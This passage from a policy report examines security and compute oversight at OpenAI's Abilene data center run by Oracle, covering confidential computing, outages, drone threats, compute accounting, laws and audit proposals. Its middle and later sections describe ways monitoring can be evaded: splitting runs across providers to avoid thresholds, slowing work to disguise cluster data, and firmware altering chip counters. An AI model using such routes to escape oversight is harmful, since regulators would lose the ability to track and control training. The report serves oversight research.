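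None of the three incidents is known to have affected OpenAI's systems. Two involved old servers and the third a business application, so they say little about the security of newly built data halls in Texas, but they do show how Oracle discloses breaches. It was fairly quick to publish a warning about E-Business Suite once the extortion emails arrived. In the other two cases it mostly told customers in private, and its public denial about the login servers misled many people. A government that wants to know about a break-in at Abilene shouldn't rely on Oracle to report it voluntarily.

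### What encryption can hide from Oracle

OpenAI could reduce how much it has to trust Oracle by using confidential computing, which is meant to keep data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware. Companies routinely encrypt stored files, but a chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights before it can use them. Nvidia warns that whoever administers the system can then read the models and data.

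The chip first signs a report with a built-in secret key to prove what it is and what software it is running. OpenAI's key server checks the report and sends the decryption key only if everything matches. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory and encrypts anything that leaves. An Oracle administrator who controlled the rest of the machine would see only encrypted data.

RAND includes the technique in SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a good next step, although it wasn't ready for full-scale use in 2024. OpenAI proposed something similar that year, with weights that only authorized chips could decrypt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a team that works on it. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI uses the technique at Abilene.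 The encryption OpenAI announced for Astra's saved copies could be ordinary encryption of stored files.

Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips support confidential computing, but the protection has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that the chips rely on a protected area of the machine's main processor for some of the isolation, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks on the hardware. This is a problem when the party to guard against has the hardware in its building. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, among others.

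Even with perfect confidential computing, Oracle would still know how many chips OpenAI was using, how much power they drew and roughly how much data went in and out. It could also switch the chips off.

### Power, weather and drones

Epoch AI's public satellite viewer labels the Abilene site's substation, on-site power plant, backup power and cooling equipment. These images let outsiders check on construction but could also help someone plan an attack, although a site that large would be easy to find without them.

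Abilene draws power from the grid and its own gas turbines. It has two substations, the larger able to handle about a gigawatt. Oracle's other sites have less varied power sources, according to Epoch AI's April survey. Wisconsin and Michigan are to rely on the grid, Shackelford on its own gas-fired plant, and New Mexico on gas as well. Wheatley reports that plans for the New Mexico site's gas pipeline have already had problems.

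On-site gas power protects a data center from grid failures, but the gas supply and the grid can fail together. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas cut gas production and shut down power plants, leaving millions of people without electricity.

Cold weather in the winter of 2025–26 damaged the liquid cooling at Abilene and took "several buildings" offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware. Only two buildings were running at the time, so the outage may have stopped the entire working site, or about 15 percent of OpenAI's compute. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reports that the outage hurt relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, the site's developer. OpenAI apparently held Crusoe responsible for the cooling, which fits the division of work at the site.

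In a deliberate attack on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Iran threatened to attack Stargate UAE, which Oracle is to help operate, if the United States struck Iranian power plants, w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reported in April. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also listed 18 technology companies, including Oracle, as "legitimate targets". The Emirates was preparing air defenses around the site, according to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*. The site had not been attacked as of April 6, according to the OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

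Abilene, Texas, is far out of range of Iran's drones, so we can infer little from the Gulf attacks about the odds of an attack there. The attacks matter more for deciding where to build the next sites. An American export license can require access controls and careful record-keeping at a site in Abu Dhabi, but these measures don't protect it from drones.

### A few large sites or many small ones?

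Five campuses are easier to guard than fifty, and shielding, guards and inspections cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion, so spending $300 million on extra security would add only about 1 percent. The SL5 draft would also favor large sites for training. It requires machines with access to the most sensitive weights to be grouped within single facilities and restricts transfers between facilities, which could make it impractical to train one model across several campuses.

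Large sites have an added security problem because they take years to finish. In July 2026, at about the time OpenAI was developing Astra, construction crews were still working on four of Abilene's buildings, next to four that were already running.

Concentration protects model weights most before release, when OpenAI can keep them in one or two places. To serve a popular model, a company usually has to copy the weights to many data centers, some of them run by other providers. A thief needs only one copy, so better guards at Abilene would just send the thief elsewhere. Some developers have even kept weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI.

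Outages do more damage when computing is concentrated at one large site. If the cost of Abilene is spread over five years, a week without the site wastes about $120 million of equipment time. OpenAI could shift some ChatGPT traffic to other providers, but moving a large training run would be harder, since few other sites have enough free chips. A provider with many smaller sites would lose less in any one failure but would have more buildings to guard.

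## What would monitoring and licensing rules require of Oracle?

As of December 2026, no US law appears to require Oracle to tell anyone how much computing OpenAI uses or what OpenAI does with it. The AI safety laws now in force apply to OpenAI, as the developer. Researchers have also proposed duties for compute providers such as Oracle. The most detailed proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), would have providers help AI regulators roughly as banks help fight money laundering, by checking customers, keeping records, reporting suspicious activity and sometimes refusing service.

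### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues divide the work into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. A securer protects the customer's models and data from theft. Oracle already does this by guarding the machines, and a law could set the standard it must meet, as US rules do for data centers that hold health or defense data.

Record keeping would be the least burdensome requirement for Oracle, because it already has to know how many chips OpenAI rents, and for how long, to bill it. The law would specify which records Oracle must keep, for how many years, and who may see them. Oracle might not have to report anything, since it could hold the records until an official with legal authority asked for them. After an accident, the records could help investigators work out where and when OpenAI had trained the model involved.

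As a verifier, Oracle would check what its customers claim. If OpenAI told the government that it had trained several small models and no large one, Oracle would compare that claim with its own data and ask OpenAI to explain any mismatch.

As an enforcer, a cloud provider restricts a customer's computing when the customer breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to close an account, and providers do so routinely. Blocking a single model is not currently feasible, because a provider can't tell which models a customer is running without looking at its code or data. Oracle could give OpenAI fewer chips, or none, but it couldn't switch off Astra alone.

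Oracle relies so heavily on OpenAI's payments that it is a doubtful choice to verify OpenAI's compliance or enforce the rules. Heim and colleagues warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in close partnerships such as OpenAI's with Microsoft. They suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and operating licenses that a dishonest provider could lose.

### What Oracle can see

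The table follows Heim and colleagues' survey of what cloud companies know about their customers.

| Type of data | Examples | Do providers usually have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, payment details, login locations | Yes | Often |
| Billing records | Chips rented, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Sometimes, by slowing the work down |
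| Chip measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Sometimes, by slowing the work down |
| Code and data | Training data, model design, test results | No | Doesn't arise |

Most proposals for regulating cloud companies start with identifying their customers. A know-your-customer rule makes sense for a provider with thousands of customers, some of which might be fronts for a foreign army. It adds little at Abilene, where OpenAI is the only tenant. It would be more useful to know how much computing OpenAI uses there and for what.

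Workload classification is meant to answer the second question. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to involve tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic with the internet. Serving ChatGPT users looks different, if only because their questions and the answers travel over the internet. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs could distinguish AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy.

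The classifier may be less accurate at Abilene. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no systematic test of how well such classifiers work against deliberate evasion. Training has also changed since 2024. Developers now use a lot of computing power to have a model produce answers that a grader scores, and from the outside this can look much like serving users.

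Oracle can't learn from hardware data whether OpenAI ran a particular safety test, what the result was or what data went into a model. Confidential computing might eventually let OpenAI prove these facts to Oracle or a regulator without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these methods in real use.

Customers may object that monitoring breaches their confidentiality. This is a strong argument against letting Oracle read OpenAI's code, which Heim and colleagues also oppose. It is a weaker argument against using billing records, because Oracle already has them. Even a total from those records would be valuable to OpenAI's competitors, though, so the agency that received it would have to keep it secret. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect secrets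 better, but it would also let Oracle decide whether there were grounds to suspect its biggest customer.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting is meant to answer the question of how much. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula that a provider could apply to each customer:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

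The complete Abilene campus should have about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If OpenAI used all of them at 40 percent utilization, meaning that the work achieved 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. They would pass 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in European law, in about seven hours, and 10²⁶, the usual American threshold, in just under three days. The 40 percent is an assumption, but even at 30 percent, reaching 10²⁶ would take a little under four days.

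In 90 days the campus would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Oracle could bill the same number of chip-hours whether OpenAI had trained one model, trained thirty models each just over the American threshold, or trained nothing and served ChatGPT users the whole time. The total therefore sets only an upper limit on the largest training run. To estimate the size of any single run, Oracle would have to work out which chips were exchanging data with each other, and for how long.

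The thresholds were set when very few training runs came near them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected a few companies to each attempt one or two frontier runs a year. OpenAI could now pass the 10²⁶ threshold twice a week using all of Abilene's chips, or once in 90 days using about 3 percent of them. The threshold still separates OpenAI from a university laboratory, but it no longer identifies OpenAI's exceptional runs.

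Regulators could raise the threshold, but they might then miss dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. They would also need reports more often than the twice-yearly ones Avellar and Grunewald suggest for export controls, because Abilene could pass 10²⁶ operations more than sixty times in half a year.

OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, CoreWeave, Amazon and others, so it could get around a threshold that each provider checked separately. For example, it could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations at Abilene, copy the weights to another company's chips and finish there. Neither provider would see a run above the 10²⁶ threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of use as well as the total, which would flag any customer with enough chips to cross the threshold quickly. Avellar and Grunewald propose a system for sharing information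 between cloud companies, similar to the one US banks use against fraud. Sending the figures straight to a regulator might be better, because Oracle and Microsoft compete for OpenAI's business and shouldn't share its plans with each other.

### Rules that lapsed or failed

Under President Biden, the US government came close to regulating hosts directly. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, and with fast enough internal networks, to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Oracle would have had to report the Abilene campus. Its peak speed is about twenty times the threshold in 8-bit operations and ten times in 16-bit, and each of its eight buildings would exceed the threshold alone. Developers had to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked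 the order in January 2025.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a very capable model. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule, which wouldn't have covered an American customer like OpenAI.

California's SB 1047 would have required the most of Oracle. It used the same 10²⁰ figure to define a computing cluster. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to record who the customer was and what it wanted the computing for, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September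 2024. California might have struggled to enforce it on machines in Texas, but legislators have already drafted duties that would fit Oracle's position well.

Oracle's best-known statement on cloud regulation concerns a different kind of rule, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could get and set conditions for American cloud companies building abroad. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, argued on the company's blog that it was one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the US technology industry and would hand much of the world market to Chinese companies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

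Glueck was objecting to limits on Oracle's foreign sales, which would cost the company far more than counting a US customer's chip-hours. Oracle doesn't seem to have taken a public position on reporting requirements in the US.

### Laws in force or with a start date

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has none of the duties that SB 1047 would have placed on operators of computing clusters. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of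 2027 and will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, and must document how much computing the training took.

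These laws would affect Oracle mostly through its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI can't meet a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident at Abilene if Oracle takes a month to disclose it, so OpenAI has good reason to demand quick notice. Illinois's auditors may also want security evidence that only Oracle has. But Oracle would owe these contractual obligations to OpenAI, which can waive them.

Congress could still override the state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a federal draft from June 2026 could have preempted three state laws on frontier developers.

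The thresholds in these laws also count only the computing used to train a model, not the computing used to run it. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari points out that a developer can get more out of a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In his example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass takes only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. Oracle could help a little, since it can estimate how much computing OpenAI uses to run models, but it couldn't tell a million students asking for help with essays from a smaller number of agents breaking into computer networks. Monitoring for misuse has to start with OpenAI, which can see what its users ask for.

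### Proposals in Washington

Recent federal work on cloud computing has mostly been about China. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions. It could affect Stargate UAE, which Oracle is to help operate, but it does not target OpenAI's use of Abilene.

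Three bills have a similar focus:

- The Remote Access Security Act would give the same agency explicit power to regulate remote access to advanced chips. It was still before Congress in July, according to Avellar and Grunewald.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. A House committee passed it unanimously in March.
- The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

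None of them would make Oracle report on an American customer in Texas.

The main bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would receive registrations and incident reports and could raise the bill's compute threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would also license independent organizations to assess safety frameworks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says these assessments would cover each very large developer. The bill's main duties therefore fall on companies like OpenAI, and Oracle would probably matter only as a source of evidence. The bill was pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

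Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to frontier models for testing, but not the power to block their release. It defines those models by what they can do and sets no fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A regulator under that bill would therefore have less use for Oracle's count of operations.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress leaked in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is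 today. Anthropic has promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Oracle could presumably still rent out Abilene to run existing models, but demand for new training sites would collapse.

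The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Where a license could attach

No US law requires a license to develop or host frontier AI. If Congress required one, Oracle's obligations would depend on what the license covered.

Licensing the developer would be the easiest rule for Oracle to follow. Oracle would check that OpenAI had a license before renting it chips, and would stop renting them if the government withdrew the license. Oracle wouldn't need to know anything about OpenAI's work.

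Licensing each training run would require much more of Oracle. Belfield compares it to the approval that regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. OpenAI presumably doesn't have to ask Oracle before it starts a run on chips it already rents, so Oracle would have to add a check. Oracle might hold back some of the chips until OpenAI produced a permit, then count operations and stop the run if it exceeded the approved amount. A run approved for 10²⁷ operations would reach that limit in about four weeks on the full campus. Oracle would have to rely on workload classification, the least proven part of the scheme, to tell that run apart from other work on the site.

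A license for the data center would bind Oracle. Its conditions could include a security standard, accurate records and access for inspectors. Heim and colleagues compare this to the licensing of critical infrastructure. Congress would have to decide whether the license should be held by Oracle, which owns the chips, or Crusoe, which developed the building. Licensing would do the most to address Oracle's conflict of interest, because covering for OpenAI would put Oracle's own business at risk. But a government would probably not close a $31 billion site over inaccurate records, so the law would also need smaller penalties that officials would be willing to use.

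Belfield also discusses requiring approval before a model is released. This requirement would fall almost entirely on OpenAI, since Oracle can't tell an approved model from an unapproved one.

### Checks that don't rely on Oracle's word

An outside auditor could repeat the compute calculation from Oracle's allocation logs and bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose such audits for cloud companies under export controls. They rate the audits as moderately effective and note that the US has no system for accrediting the auditors. An auditor at Abilene could also compare Oracle's figures with Nvidia's delivery records and the site's electricity use. The grid operator's meter wouldn't record all of that electricity, because the campus has its own gas turbines.

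Physical inspections help, but people can fake what inspectors see. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and replacing them with non-working replicas that had serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should both read the labels and test whether the equipment runs.

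*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a check on network traffic. Devices on every cable in and out of the data center would compute a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data was. The auditor would keep the hashes, and the company would keep the data. Later, the auditor could pick some hashes at random and have the company send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and check that it matched what the company had declared. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it.

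The auditor wouldn't have to trust Oracle or OpenAI, and the two companies could watch the auditor's line to make sure only hashes went out. But nobody has yet deployed such a device at a site like Abilene. The design depends on physical monitoring to rule out hidden cables, and on rerunning AI computations exactly, which is difficult. It also wouldn't stop a secret training run, though it would make it hard to get the resulting model out of the building unnoticed. And OpenAI would have to store its users' conversations for as long as the auditor might ask for them, which many users wouldn't like.

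Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because they were built for debugging and firmware can alter them. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that stop working after a set number of operations. Oracle has already filled most of Abilene with chips that have no tamper-resistant meter, so for the next few years a regulator there would have to rely on bills, logs and inspections.
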